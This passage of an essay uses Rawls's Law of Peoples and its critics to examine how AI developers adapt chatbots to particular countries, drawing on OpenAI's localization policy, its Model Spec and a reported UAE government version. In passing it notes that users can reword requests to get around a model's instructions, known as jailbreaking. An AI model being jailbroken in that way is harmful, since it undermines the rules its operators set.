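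Tan's alternative is fairly mild. He would deny Kazanistan good standing in the Society of Peoples, but he distinguishes judging a government from enforcing the judgment. A war must also be a last resort, have proper authorization and a reasonable chance of success, and do no more harm than its aim justifies. Tan expects few wars for liberal rights to meet these conditions. He prefers public criticism, negotiation, cultural exchange and trade incentives, with trade penalties in some cases. Liberal governments would have to give reasons for their criticisms, answer replies in good faith, and accept criticism of their own illiberal practices.

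He exaggerates his disagreement with Rawls when he says that Rawls leaves no principled basis for criticizing decent peoples, since Rawls explicitly permits such criticism. They do disagree about whether liberals should use incentives and penalties, and about whether liberals should recognize Kazanistan as an equal.

### Those to whom liberals owe a justification

Porter (2012), in *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, argues that critics have misunderstood why Rawls wants decent peoples to be able to accept the Law of Peoples. On Porter's reading, Rawls started from the principle that liberals owe a justification to anyone who complies with the liberal principles that apply to them. The critics assume that he first decided which societies deserved toleration. Some of the people who comply cannot accept a fully liberal argument for the principles, so liberals must look for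 an argument that they can accept.

Within a liberal society, an example might be a devout woman who obeys the law, respects her neighbors' religious freedom and accepts the result when her party loses. She thinks a good life consists in obeying God, so an argument based on the supreme value of personal autonomy means nothing to her. But she complies with liberal principles, so liberals owe her a different argument, perhaps that no religion is safe if another can use the state against it.

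Merova, the imaginary kingdom with the honest ministers, is in a similar position internationally. It keeps its treaties, leaves its neighbors alone and honors human rights, as the eight principles of the Law of Peoples require, but it cannot accept an argument that begins with free and equal citizens. On Porter's account, liberals therefore owe it an argument it can accept. Merova is a government and the devout woman holds a religious doctrine, but that difference doesn't matter because both comply.

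In *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, Pietro Maffettone calls this a strong answer to Tan. In his summary, liberals owe this justification only to those who comply "for the right reasons", so a state that kept its treaties out of fear would not qualify. His doctoral thesis, *The coherence and defensibility of Rawls' law of peoples* (2013), defends Rawls similarly. It argues that Rawls's domestic and international theories apply the same idea of public justification in different political contexts, and that critics have mistaken the difference in context for a double standard.

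Porter's reply answers the charge of circularity well, since nobody has to decide in advance that Merova deserves toleration. But the reply depends on which principles "apply" to Merova. If every government ought to treat its citizens as equals, Merova does not comply, and liberals owe it no more argument than they owe the Catholic party.

Rawls says in §12.1 that the principles of justice for a liberal democracy do not hold for "the basic structures of all societies". Yet in §11.2 he uses liberal principles to judge decent societies, and finds that they do not treat their members justly as free and equal citizens. He could reply that liberals may criticize a society for violating a principle without making compliance a condition of good standing. Tan would ask why denying equal citizenship only exposes a society to criticism, when permitting slavery also deprives it of good standing. Porter's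 principle does not explain this difference, so this part of Tan's objection remains unanswered.

### Whether a decent people must be oppressive

Maffettone also responds to an objection that he attributes to Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney. It starts from three general facts about democratic societies that Rawls sets out in *Political Liberalism*, his book on how citizens who disagree about religion and morality can share a just democracy:

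1. Disagreement about religion, philosophy and morality is permanent.
2. A society could keep its members loyal to one comprehensive doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power.
3. A democracy cannot last without serious conflict unless its citizens support it willingly.

Kazanistan has religious minorities and dissenters, and there is no reason to expect them to disappear. Its idea of justice comes from one comprehensive doctrine, Islam. If Rawls's claim about oppression (his second fact) holds there too, Kazanistan's rulers must be using oppression to keep the country united. But Rawls describes a society that most of its members support freely, and that support is much of why it seems worthy of respect. So either his claim is not generally true, or a society like Kazanistan could not exist as he describes it.

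Maffettone replies that "oppression is a derivative concept". To call a use of power oppressive, a critic needs a standard for how governments should use power, and that standard comes from an idea of justice. Every government suppresses some differences between people. A liberal state may forbid a man to marry a second wife, or require children to learn arithmetic even if their parents want them to study only scripture. Most liberals do not call this oppression, because they think a government may do these things.

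In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls's standard is the set of basic liberties that citizens have in a democracy. A democratic government could not keep everyone in one faith without violating their freedom to speak, publish and convert. A critic who applies the same standard to Kazanistan assumes that Kazanistan ought to be liberal, which is what the critic is trying to prove.

Maffettone does not take the easier course of admitting that decent societies are oppressive but asking liberals to tolerate them for the sake of peace. Toleration in Rawls's sense includes respect, and it would be odd to respect a society for its institutions while calling them oppressive.

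This clears Rawls of contradicting himself, but it does not show that Kazanistan could stay united without oppression. A critic can judge oppression by Rawls's own list of human rights, which he applies to every society. By that list, a government that jailed Muslims for converting to Christianity would be oppressive, while one that only kept Christians off the highest court would not. Whether Kazanistan could stay united without oppression is partly a factual question. Suppose that over several generations a third of its Muslims left the faith and began to resent their exclusion from high office. The rulers could open those offices to them or make it harder to leave Islam. Rawls's theory allows only the first, but he gives little reason to expect that rulers would choose it.

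The objection also overstates how much agreement Kazanistan needs. Rawls requires its Christians to see the law as imposing real duties on them, not to believe in Islam. They might accept those duties because the law protects their churches and officials answer their complaints. His claim about oppression concerns a whole society's loyalty to one doctrine, so it does not straightforwardly apply to a state that lets minorities keep their own.

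I find Maffettone's second reply less persuasive. He points out that Rawls's account of deep and permanent disagreement concerns people who live under free institutions. Members of a decent society would disagree too, but perhaps less deeply, so we shouldn't assume that their government faces the same problem as a liberal one.

That may be true, but it matters why they disagree less. If nobody in Kazanistan may publish the case for a secular state, few people will come to believe in one, and their agreement will partly result from the restriction. Tan suspects that a hierarchical society with no visible dissent may be a "successfully" tyrannical one, whose rulers have used religious or political indoctrination to stop opposing views from forming. He would be just as suspicious of a liberal society without dissent. Maffettone does not deny that dissent would exist in a decent society, and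 he relies on the government's duty to take it seriously. But that duty does not help people who never hear the arguments that might have led them to dissent.

### Churches, universities and the freedom to leave

In §8.4, Rawls considers the objection that it is inconsistent to treat peoples as equals when some of them do not treat their own members equally. On this view, equality ultimately matters between individuals, and a society can claim equal treatment from other societies only if it treats its own members equally. For example, a king who demands equal standing for his country but does not grant it to his subjects seems to be inconsistent.

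Rawls replies with a comparison to the Catholic and Congregational churches, which a government can consult as equals despite their different internal structures. He says the same of universities, including those that give some voters more votes than others in choosing a president.

These examples show that Rawls is not inconsistent. But liberals accept unequal churches partly because of the laws that surround them. As Rawls explains in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (§5.2), a liberal state does not make the Catholic Church elect its bishops, but it also does not treat heresy or apostasy as crimes, and church members may leave their faith whenever they like. In *Non-Domination and Political Liberal Citizenship Education*, Neufeld (2019) argues that all students should learn that they have an enforceable right to leave any association, including a religious community, and how to use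 that right.

A woman who leaves her church in Boston can still vote, and her vote counts as much as her former bishop's. If the church harasses her for leaving, she can go to a court that the church does not control. A non-Muslim lawyer in Kazanistan who wants to become a senior judge is not also a citizen of a wider society that gives her these protections. Kazanistan's own courts make the final decision on her complaint, and she can escape their authority only by leaving the country.

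Emigrating would probably be much harder for her than leaving a church. Tan notes that she would lose her friends and a familiar language and culture, and quotes Rawls's remark in *Political Liberalism* that leaving one's society "is a grave step". She would also need another country to admit her, but Rawls gives peoples at least a qualified right to limit immigration, and she could not claim asylum from a society that does not persecute her. Tan adds that accepting her as a refugee would imply that Kazanistan had treated her unjustly, which would be awkward for a theory in which Kazanistan is a member in good standing of the Society of Peoples.

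Leaving a church can also be very hard. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may lose her family, home and job all at once, and Tan notes that philosophers dispute whether a right to leave protects people enough even in these cases. But a person who leaves a church remains a citizen with the same legal rights as those who stayed, whereas the Kazanistani lawyer gives up one state's protection with no guarantee of another's.

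Rawls's comparison with churches works for its limited purpose in §8.4, which is to show that internally unequal bodies can sometimes deal with one another as equals. It would be a poor defense of the inequality inside Kazanistan. Liberals accept a church's hierarchy partly because its members are free to leave, and leaving a country is much harder.

Liberal countries are also hard to leave. A Norwegian who wants to live under religious law would have to abandon his home and find a state that would take him. So the difficulty of leaving cannot by itself disqualify decent societies. But because most members of any state have to live with its decisions, the state owes them more than a church owes its members. Rawls does ask more of Kazanistan than a liberal state asks of the Catholic Church, which need not consult every group of Catholics or answer their objections on the merits. A liberal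 could reasonably doubt whether consultation makes up for the lack of equal citizenship, and the comparison with churches doesn't help decide that.

### When peoples agree but their members do not

The philosopher Michael Blake argues in *Toleration and Reciprocity* (2002) that Rawls's approach works better within a democracy than between countries. Within a democracy, looking for terms that everyone can accept makes institutions stable and also respects each individual as someone who can make moral judgments. Between countries, Blake argues, liberals must choose between stable relations among states and respect for individuals.

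Within a liberal society, toleration and justification to each person go together because the people who must accept the terms also live under them. In the Law of Peoples, the parties are whole peoples. Rawls's imagined Kazanistan and its neighbors could agree on the eight principles and keep them for a century without a Kazanistani lawyer ever receiving a reason for her exclusion from high office that she could accept as an equal.

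Porter's reply to Tan has the same weakness. Porter explains why liberals owe Merova a justification that Merova can accept, but not what they owe a Merovan whose religion keeps her out of high office. Tan imagines a decent society in which women may protest their political subordination only through male heads of household or religious or tribal leaders. Those leaders could accept the Law of Peoples on everyone's behalf without asking the women.

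Tan therefore sides with Beitz and Pogge, who want one global original position for individuals. He considers Samuel Freeman's argument that representatives of liberal peoples care only about justice in their own societies. They would want other peoples to be decent, because governments that abuse their own populations tend to threaten others, but they would have no reason to insist that these peoples be liberal. Tan grants that this may be right about representatives of peoples, but replies that representatives of individuals would insist on liberal societies.

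In a draft paper, *Political Liberalism Abroad* (2007), Blake accepts that Rawls gives some reason to choose stability but develops the alternative. He starts from political liberalism's requirement that political coercion be justifiable to every individual subject to it. On this view, Blake says, political communities would have to justify what they do at home using the moral ideas of political liberalism. Kazanistan would then owe the lawyer a justification that it probably could not give.

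Rawls would deny that he wants only stability. In §5.1 he distinguishes a balance of forces from stability "for the right reasons", in which peoples come to trust one another and accept the law between them as an ideal. He could add that decent governments justify their decisions to dissenters. But the trust he describes is between peoples, and a decent government's answers appeal to its own idea of justice. A minister might tell the lawyer, honestly and politely, that a Muslim people needs Muslim judges. She could understand him, as Servetus understood Calvin, and still have no reason, as an equal, to accept his answer.

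An AI developer faces Blake's choice more directly than a foreign ministry does, because individuals talk to its model. If the lawyer asked a chatbot whether her exclusion was fair and it gave her only the minister's reasons, that answer would put respect for Kazanistan ahead of respect for her.

Blake's alternative also faces a difficulty, because respect for individuals does not always count against Kazanistan. Many of its Muslims may sincerely believe in their form of government, and they can make moral judgments too. If a liberal government banned imports from Kazanistan to help the lawyer, farmers there who had never harmed her would lose their market. If the ban counts as coercion, Blake's principle would require that government to justify it to each farmer. Kazanistan's treatment of the lawyer violates the principle, but the principle also limits what outsiders may do about it. It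 does not obviously rule out criticizing Kazanistan or refusing to call it an equal, which is roughly what Tan recommends.

Maffettone accepts that liberals have two commitments that conflict abroad. They want to offer other peoples terms that those peoples can accept, and they want every individual to have liberal justice. He does not claim to settle how liberals should weigh these commitments. Rawls gives priority to the first without contradicting himself. A liberal who gave priority to the second, and refused Kazanistan equal standing while leaving it in peace, would be just as consistent.

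## How developers adapt AI models to a country

A developer has to build into its product a choice between giving priority to a society's institutions and giving priority to each individual user. It can train the model further, give it standing instructions, filter questions and answers, or tell users what it has changed. These methods differ in whether they alter the model itself, who controls them, how they fail, and whether users could detect them.

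### Further training

A language model first learns from a large collection of text, and its developer then trains it on a smaller set of examples to shape how it answers, a stage called post-training. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI uses post-training to adapt ChatGPT to a country because retraining the model would cost too much. To improve how ChatGPT handles a local dialect, for example, the company can adjust the model to make better use of the samples of that dialect in its original data.

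Post-training requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. OpenAI does not release the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so a government that wants to change them needs the company's cooperation. If a developer has trained a model to praise a ruling family, the praise looks to users like any other answer.

Training is also imprecise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why models do not fully follow the Model Spec, the company's public description of how they should behave. Training cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. For example, a model trained to decline jokes about a country's current king might also refuse to explain why the French executed Louis XVI.

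OpenAI tested its own models on 596 short prompts, each of which checks one requirement of its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the newest model tested, 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so its high score warrants some caution. The prompts imitated everyday requests and did not try to trick the models, so someone determined to get around a restriction would probably succeed more often than these figures suggest. The test also did not measure how well a model would follow rules written for a single country.

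### Standing instructions

A developer can also write instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source. The company's fixed rules have the highest authority, followed by its system messages, which can vary with the product or the type of user. Instructions from any business or agency that builds an app on the model rank below these, followed by the user's requests.

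Suppose a ministry builds a housing chatbot on an OpenAI model and instructs it to explain the government's policy without discussing objections. A resident asks what the objections are. The ministry's instruction outranks her request, so the model should decline to answer unless the instruction conflicts with OpenAI's rules.

She may never learn why it declined. According to the Spec, users may not know about either kind of instruction, and even the ministry may not know that OpenAI has added a system message. The company or the ministry can rewrite its instructions much faster than anyone can retrain a model. But models sometimes misread instructions, and users can often word their requests to get around them, which is called jailbreaking.

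### Filters and notices

A filter is a separate program that checks what the user types or what the model writes, and can block or replace it. The filter is controlled by whoever runs the product, which may be the developer, a business or a government agency. Users will usually notice when an answer is blocked, but may not notice when a filter has edited one. Reading OpenAI's Model Spec would not help the user find out, because OpenAI says the document describes the model and not other parts of the product, such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

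Filters are a familiar tool. Albergotti notes that Facebook, Google and Apple have long had to censor content to operate in some countries, and have become good at it using software and human moderators. Chatbots are harder to censor because deleting a post removes it for everyone, whereas a model writes a new answer for each user and may phrase a banned point differently each time. A filter strict enough to catch every variation will probably also block harmless answers, such as a history essay that mentions a banned party.

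A notice tells the user that the developer has withheld or changed something. The developer controls it, and it is the only one of these methods that users are meant to see. It fails if the product doesn't detect an omission. That is fairly unlikely when a filter deletes a paragraph, because the program can record the deletion and trigger a notice. It is much more likely when the developer has trained the model not to bring a subject up, because there may be no deletion to record. A developer that wants to be open about its changes therefore has a reason to make them with filters and instructions, even if training would produce smoother answers.

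### OpenAI's localization policy

In February 2026 OpenAI published its policy on localization, the adaptation of a model to one country. The policy distinguishes limits that apply to every use of OpenAI's models from additional promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. This distinction comes from the "red-line principles" at the start of the Model Spec.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions and apps built on OpenAI's models |
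|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Required | Required |
| No use for manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, or eroding civic participation | Required | Required |
| Protection of users' privacy | Required | Required |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Openness about the important rules behind the model's behavior | Required | Encouraged |
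| Localization does not override the Spec's binding rules | Required, except for legal compliance | Encouraged |

OpenAI says that localizing ChatGPT may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. The company also promises to identify anything it adds.

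Keeping all of these promises is hard when a law bans reporting some of the facts. Suppose a government prohibits reports about strikes, and a user asks how work on the new port is going. ChatGPT describes the cranes and the deeper harbor, and adds that the law prevents it from discussing labor disputes. The user knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but the answer still changes the balance of facts by making the project seem to be going better than it is.

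In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI deals with this conflict more openly, saying that localization should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline" except to comply with the law. Guidelines are the Spec's weakest defaults and cover matters such as style. OpenAI can therefore make ChatGPT more formal to suit local taste, but can make it less objective only if the law requires it. The February policy states the limit without the exception, but probably wasn't meant to withdraw it, since the policy also provides for omissions required by law.

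By Rawls's standards, the exception is very broad, because it covers both a law that a ruler issued without consulting anyone and one that a decent government adopted after answering its critics. For Rawls, that difference helps determine whether a society deserves toleration. OpenAI's red lines would still stop a government from using the model to persecute people, but they do not distinguish governments whose laws deserve deference from those that merely have the power to pass them.

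### The newest Model Spec

OpenAI replaced the Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a version built on five values. Models should serve what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, help people decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. The exception for legal compliance seems to have survived. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reports that the red-line principles, which contain the exception, are unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two earlier updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. Both dealt largely with teenagers, and the notes mention no change to localization in either.

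Mowshowitz observes that when OpenAI explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules, it now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" and less on preventing physical harm, though the October 2025 version already mentioned laws. He thinks this change is a mistake. If OpenAI counted a non-liberal society's censorship law as applicable, neither users nor the businesses that build on the model could override it.

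OpenAI also added a default about following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is sensible for most everyday requests, such as how to address a judge at a wedding. But someone who asks whether to report a corrupt judge may live where people are expected to keep quiet, in which case he is unsure whether to follow that custom. Another new default, on supporting human agency, would favor helping him think the decision through. A localized model could behave very differently depending on which default its developer trained more strongly.

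Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's use of rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which he describes as emphasizing character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a localized answer breaks a rule than whether it shows good character, but a model with good judgment might do better in a situation that no rule covers.

### A version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Albergotti reported on the news site Semafor that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. People familiar with the project told him that the chatbot would accommodate the country's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. OpenAI officials told him that it was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow a political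 line consistent with the monarchy's.

That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the UAE hoped for, not what OpenAI agreed to. The details were still under discussion. But the UAE was important to OpenAI as a source of investment as well as a customer. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, which backs the investment firm MGX. MGX had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking a further $50 billion and that Abu Dhabi's money might be crucial to raising it. A developer in that position has a financial reason to interpret its own rules generously.

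The ordinary version of ChatGPT was to remain available in the UAE. OpenAI planned to restrict only content that Emirati law prohibits, and to tell users when it did so. In Albergotti's example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might be told that the request violates local law.

The consumer promises do not appear to cover the government's version. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require organizations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions, and businesses that build on its models, to follow the consumer principles. Its promise never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity also covers only its own products. Elsewhere, explicit instructions can override the default of objectivity, so a ministry could apparently instruct its chatbot to present the monarchy's view, as long as it stayed within the red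 lines.

Those red lines prohibit manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, but where either begins is not obvious. An official who asks for the government's position on a border dispute, and gets it, has not been misled. Telling residents through a chatbot on a public website that nobody objected to a policy, when thousands had signed a petition against it, would be much closer to manipulation. Answers that are accurate but leave out every criticism fall in between, and OpenAI's wording is too general to settle whether OpenAI would allow them.

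OpenAI has a reasonable argument for giving organizations this freedom. A bank's chatbot doesn't need to present both sides of a political dispute, and anyone who wants a fuller answer can open ChatGPT. The argument is weaker for a government, because a resident who dislikes the permit office's chatbot can't go to another permit office the way a bank customer can change banks. The public also has less reason to worry if only civil servants use the product to draft letters than if the government puts it on every official website.

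Albergotti mentions that the UAE has also tried for years to develop models of its own that would be proficient in Arabic and reflect the country's culture and values. A state that builds a model can choose the original training data and everything added later, and it is not bound by a foreign company's red lines. According to Albergotti, though, only the United States and China can build the most advanced models, so a government that wants one has to bargain with a foreign developer. Control over a developer also does not guarantee the values a government wants, as the American leanings of Chinese-made models showed.

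Users can also choose other models. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media, partly because people can run freely available models on their own computers, and increasingly on their phones. Opponents of a government could distribute a model tuned to give answers that challenge the government. So a localized ChatGPT would probably most influence people who use whatever AI their school or employer provides.

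### What has happened since

OpenAI expanded its work with Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, when it signed four agreements there, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under one of them, officials use OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, which the project has converted into a form that AI systems can read. A pilot is already running on food imports. The models run in data centers inside the UAE, and human officials make the final decisions. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the partnership began early in 2026, around the time of the Semafor story. It is unclear whether the localized ChatGPT is part of the partnership.

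Checking food imports seems very different from repeating the monarchy's political line. It is also a fairly good use of AI by Rawls's standards, because the system can trace each assessment to a rule. An importer who learns which rule delayed his shipment can tell whether officials applied it correctly. But a decent government must also answer him if he thinks the rule itself is unfair. An official still has to give that answer, because a system that only compares applications with the rules cannot.

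Under another of the agreements, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE for five years. In Estonia, where OpenAI has been testing a localized ChatGPT for students, localization has meant adding the national curriculum and local teaching methods, which few people would object to. Schools in the UAE could use the models in the same way. But students also ask about history and politics, which raises harder questions. When they ask through a school's subscription, OpenAI encourages but does not require the school to tell them what the chatbot has left out.

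## Whether a duty between peoples binds a private AI company

OpenAI decided for itself what a school in the UAE must tell its students. It is a private company, and no people elected its directors. Rawls wrote about what peoples owe one another, so anyone who applies his argument to OpenAI has to explain why a duty of governments should bind a business.

The explanation would probably be that liberal peoples should respect decent peoples and let them govern themselves, and that a large AI developer can influence a foreign society about as much as a foreign ministry can. On this view, the developer should show the same respect by letting local norms shape its model and not using the model to make the society more liberal.

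### How a company differs from a people

Unlike the members of a people, OpenAI's employees and users do not share a government. A company's directors could keep promises that lose the company money, but they also have duties to investors. In this respect, a company is closer to a state, in Rawls's sense, than to a people.

Toleration between peoples is also mutual. Liberal peoples and Merova, the imaginary kingdom with the honest ministers, recognize each other as equals. A developer cannot admit Merova to the Society of Peoples or keep it out, and Merova does not owe the developer the respect it owes Norway. Merova may tax the developer, regulate its model or ban it without violating any of the eight principles.

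Companies also had no part in choosing those principles, since the parties in Rawls's original position represent peoples. In §12.1 Rawls says that his principles for a liberal democracy do not apply to churches or universities, and that the original position must change to fit each subject. A reasonably complete theory would have principles for every politically relevant subject. He mentions citizens, governments, peoples and the organizations through which peoples cooperate, but not companies, so a principle for AI developers would need its own argument.

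Gabriel makes a similar point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*. He imagines people choosing principles for AI without knowing who they are or what they believe. He expects them to choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a system that runs part of a country's health service, just as they would choose different principles for companies than for states. They would probably want any AI to be safe and might want people to be able to control it.

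The parties Gabriel imagines are individuals, and Rawls refused to put the world's individuals into one original position because that would condemn every non-liberal society in advance. His objection has less force when the parties are choosing rules for a product, because they can ask for a chatbot that does not deceive its users without deciding whether Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined Muslim society, deserves equal standing.

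Tseung (2014), in *Corporations and Rawlsian Justice*, finds that the Law of Peoples requires rather little of companies. When they operate in liberal or decent societies, they must respect treaties and basic human rights and follow the trade rules that governments have agreed on. On this reading, the duty to tolerate decent peoples binds an AI developer only through its home government.

### Refusing, criticizing and paying for reform

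Rawls argues in §7.3 against "politically enforced sanctions". A developer that stays out of Merova because translation is expensive, or because its founders dislike the water law, does not enforce a sanction. Merovans can buy a model from another developer, and the crown can go on governing.

Rawls also leaves private people freer than governments. He expects critics to keep objecting to decent societies, whether they argue from political liberalism or from a religious or philosophical doctrine (§11.2). But he says the political case for intervention must rest on the public reason of the Law of Peoples, and must prevail over any moral or religious case. So a bishop in Boston may tell Kazanistan that its religion is false, but the American government may not impose sanctions for that reason. A liberal government should not subsidize liberal reform in a decent society, but private persons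 may raise money for it (§11.3).

If a developer is simply another private party, the Law of Peoples gives it no duty to localize anything, which leaves it free to do more than most developers would want to. For example, nothing in Rawls forbids liberal donors from paying for a chatbot that argues openly for letting non-Muslims become senior judges in Kazanistan.

But Rawls objects to government money because it could look coercive, and a private donor who prints pamphlets has little power to coerce anyone. The pamphlets compete with other people's, and readers know what they are reading.

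A general-purpose model that pupils, doctors and officials consult every day differs from a campaign because its developer does not present it as one and can change its answers on a subject for the whole country at once. Someone who asks it for help with an essay about the courts has not asked for the developer's opinion of them. The freedom Rawls gives to private critics therefore applies to a developer that states its views openly, but applies much less well to one that builds them into homework help without telling anyone.

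### Dependence and home governments

Suppose Merova's clinics use a foreign model to read X-rays and nobody in the kingdom can replace it. The developer announces it will withdraw the service in a year unless the crown opens high office to religious minorities. The developer has no soldiers and is only declining to sell a service, but the crown faces much the same choice an embargo would force on it, and patients would suffer if the crown refused.

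Suppose the developer keeps serving the clinics but refuses to write the crown's publicity. The refusal puts no further pressure on Merova, and the crown can hire a writer. But in the clinics' case, the developer used something people needed as leverage for an unrelated reform. A government that did this would violate Rawls's rule against sanctions. His reasons for the rule (resentment, and a people's interest in deciding for itself) seem to apply whoever makes the threat.

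Countries differ in how much they depend on one developer. A government that cannot build an advanced model may still have several foreign suppliers or be able to run a freely available model on its own computers. A ministry that has rewritten its procedures around one product will take much longer to change supplier than someone who wants help with a letter.

A country that relies on a private developer may also depend on that developer's government. Asianet Newsable reported that in June 2026 the United States barred Anthropic from giving foreign individuals and organizations access to its latest models, and that the ban renewed calls, particularly in Europe, for countries to have their own AI.

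That ban applied to liberal countries too, so it was almost certainly not meant to reform decent ones. But if Washington ordered developers to withhold their models from Kazanistan until it let non-Muslims become senior judges, that would be a sanction in Rawls's sense, and the developers carrying it out might have no legal way to refuse. The government would be mainly at fault, which is a reason to address the duty of toleration to governments even when a company carries out the sanction.

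### Aligning a model with a society's own principles

The duties discussed so far mostly require a developer to avoid certain actions. Gabriel proposes a positive goal, which is to align AI with a society's own principles of justice. Critics in the United States already judge some systems this way, and have faulted algorithms that recommend parole for departing from ideas of fairness basic to the country's own criminal justice system.

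A private developer adds a question of authority to the three difficulties Gabriel saw in his proposal. When Americans argue about a parole algorithm, their own courts and legislatures can decide what fairness requires. But a company in San Francisco that trains a model on "Merovan principles" has to decide what those principles are. It would probably ask the ministry paying for the model, but the farmers who complained about the Saturday market might describe Merova's principles differently.

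The developer also cannot avoid the problem by turning to a worldwide consensus on AI ethics. Gabriel cites a survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 ethics codes, which found agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy. But private industry had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The meaning of these principles also varied between codes. The codes are therefore weak evidence that people in non-liberal societies have accepted any shared principles.

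Gabriel's preferred fallback, universal human rights, was designed mainly for relations between governments and individuals, and he admits that it is unclear how to turn those rights into guidance for AI. He draws on Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against "standard threats", which can change over time. Digital technology may create new ones. For example, a chatbot company might hold a record of everyone in a town who has confessed to doubting the official religion. Those people would need protection from both the company and the government.

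### Standards written for companies

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government respects those rights. Principle 12 covers at least the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two covenants that turned it into treaty law, along with basic rights at work. This list is much longer than Rawls's and includes free expression and political participation.

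The two lists can differ without contradicting each other, because Rawls's list also marks where foreign intervention may be justified. The Guiding Principles require a company to avoid taking part in violations itself and to use whatever influence it has over its business partners, but they do not require it to make a government hold elections.

Principle 23 deals with conflicts between local law and human rights. Companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights. Where local conditions make it impossible to do this fully, they should honor the principles behind the rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show what they did.

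Suppose Tolmer, the kingdom whose ministers lie about the royal orchards, orders a developer to name every user who has asked about them. The developer could challenge the order in court, though Tolmer's judges also know about the lie and may not rule impartially. BIICL, a British institute of international law, also lists complying in another way, delaying, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country. The developer might, for example, have stopped recording names before the order arrived.

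The phrase "greatest extent possible" leaves a company a lot of room. A company can nearly always leave a market, so when its directors say they could not respect a right, they often mean they could not do so and stay in the market. Leaving can also hurt people. Under Principle 19, a company that has no influence over an abusive partner should consider ending the relationship, but should also weigh the harm this would do. The developer that reads X-rays would have to take that harm seriously.

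Principle 18 comes closest to Rawls's concerns. Under it, a company should consult the people its activities may affect or, if it cannot, turn to independent experts such as human rights defenders. A developer preparing a model for Merova's schools would therefore have to ask the religious minorities what they want rather than rely on the ministry's account. Rawls's theory requires the government to consult its people, but Principle 18 requires the company to consult them even if the government already has.

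Companies, investors, academics and civil society groups founded the Global Network Initiative in 2008 to deal with government demands that threaten free expression and privacy. Google, Facebook and Microsoft have all been members. Under *The GNI Principles*, companies promise to avoid or reduce the effects of such demands but, according to a note, do not take on a state's duty to protect human rights. They apply the principles fully where they control operations, and otherwise use their best efforts to get business partners to follow them. An AI developer under these terms would have full responsibility for its own chatbot and a weaker duty for an app that a ministry builds on its model. OpenAI's policy contains a similar distinction.

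The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* also require members to compare local law with human rights norms and the requirements of the rule of law. But *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* explains that the organization does not tell a company whether to enter or leave a country. Independent assessors review how each company has behaved, but their individual reports are confidential, so a user in Tolmer can read a general summary but not what her chatbot's developer did when the ministry contacted it.

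### Local norms and universal limits

These standards address local law more than local custom. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee tried to cover both with their integrative social contracts theory. It gives communities a "moral free space" in which norms may differ, limited by "hypernorms", very general principles that apply everywhere. The management scholars Freeman and Harris (2009) describe hypernorms as principles people might agree to behind a veil of ignorance.

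A manager abroad could thus follow a local custom of giving presents to new customers, but could not buy from a supplier who used slaves, even if everyone in town approved of the supplier. As *Can Hypernorms be Justified?* explains, Donaldson and Dunfee deny that a norm is legitimate just because a community holds it.

This theory is closer to what an AI developer needs than a theory of foreign policy, because it is written for businesses and covers everyday conduct. But its usefulness depends on what the hypernorms are. *Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination* applies the theory to managers in countries that tolerate sex discrimination, and concludes that nothing Donaldson and Dunfee had written by then would make even the most blatant discrimination there unethical. Rawls leaves a similar gap by excluding the Universal Declaration's article on equal pay from human rights proper.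 A developer that wanted its model to treat women fairly at work would need to supply the principle itself.

### Hsieh on multinationals

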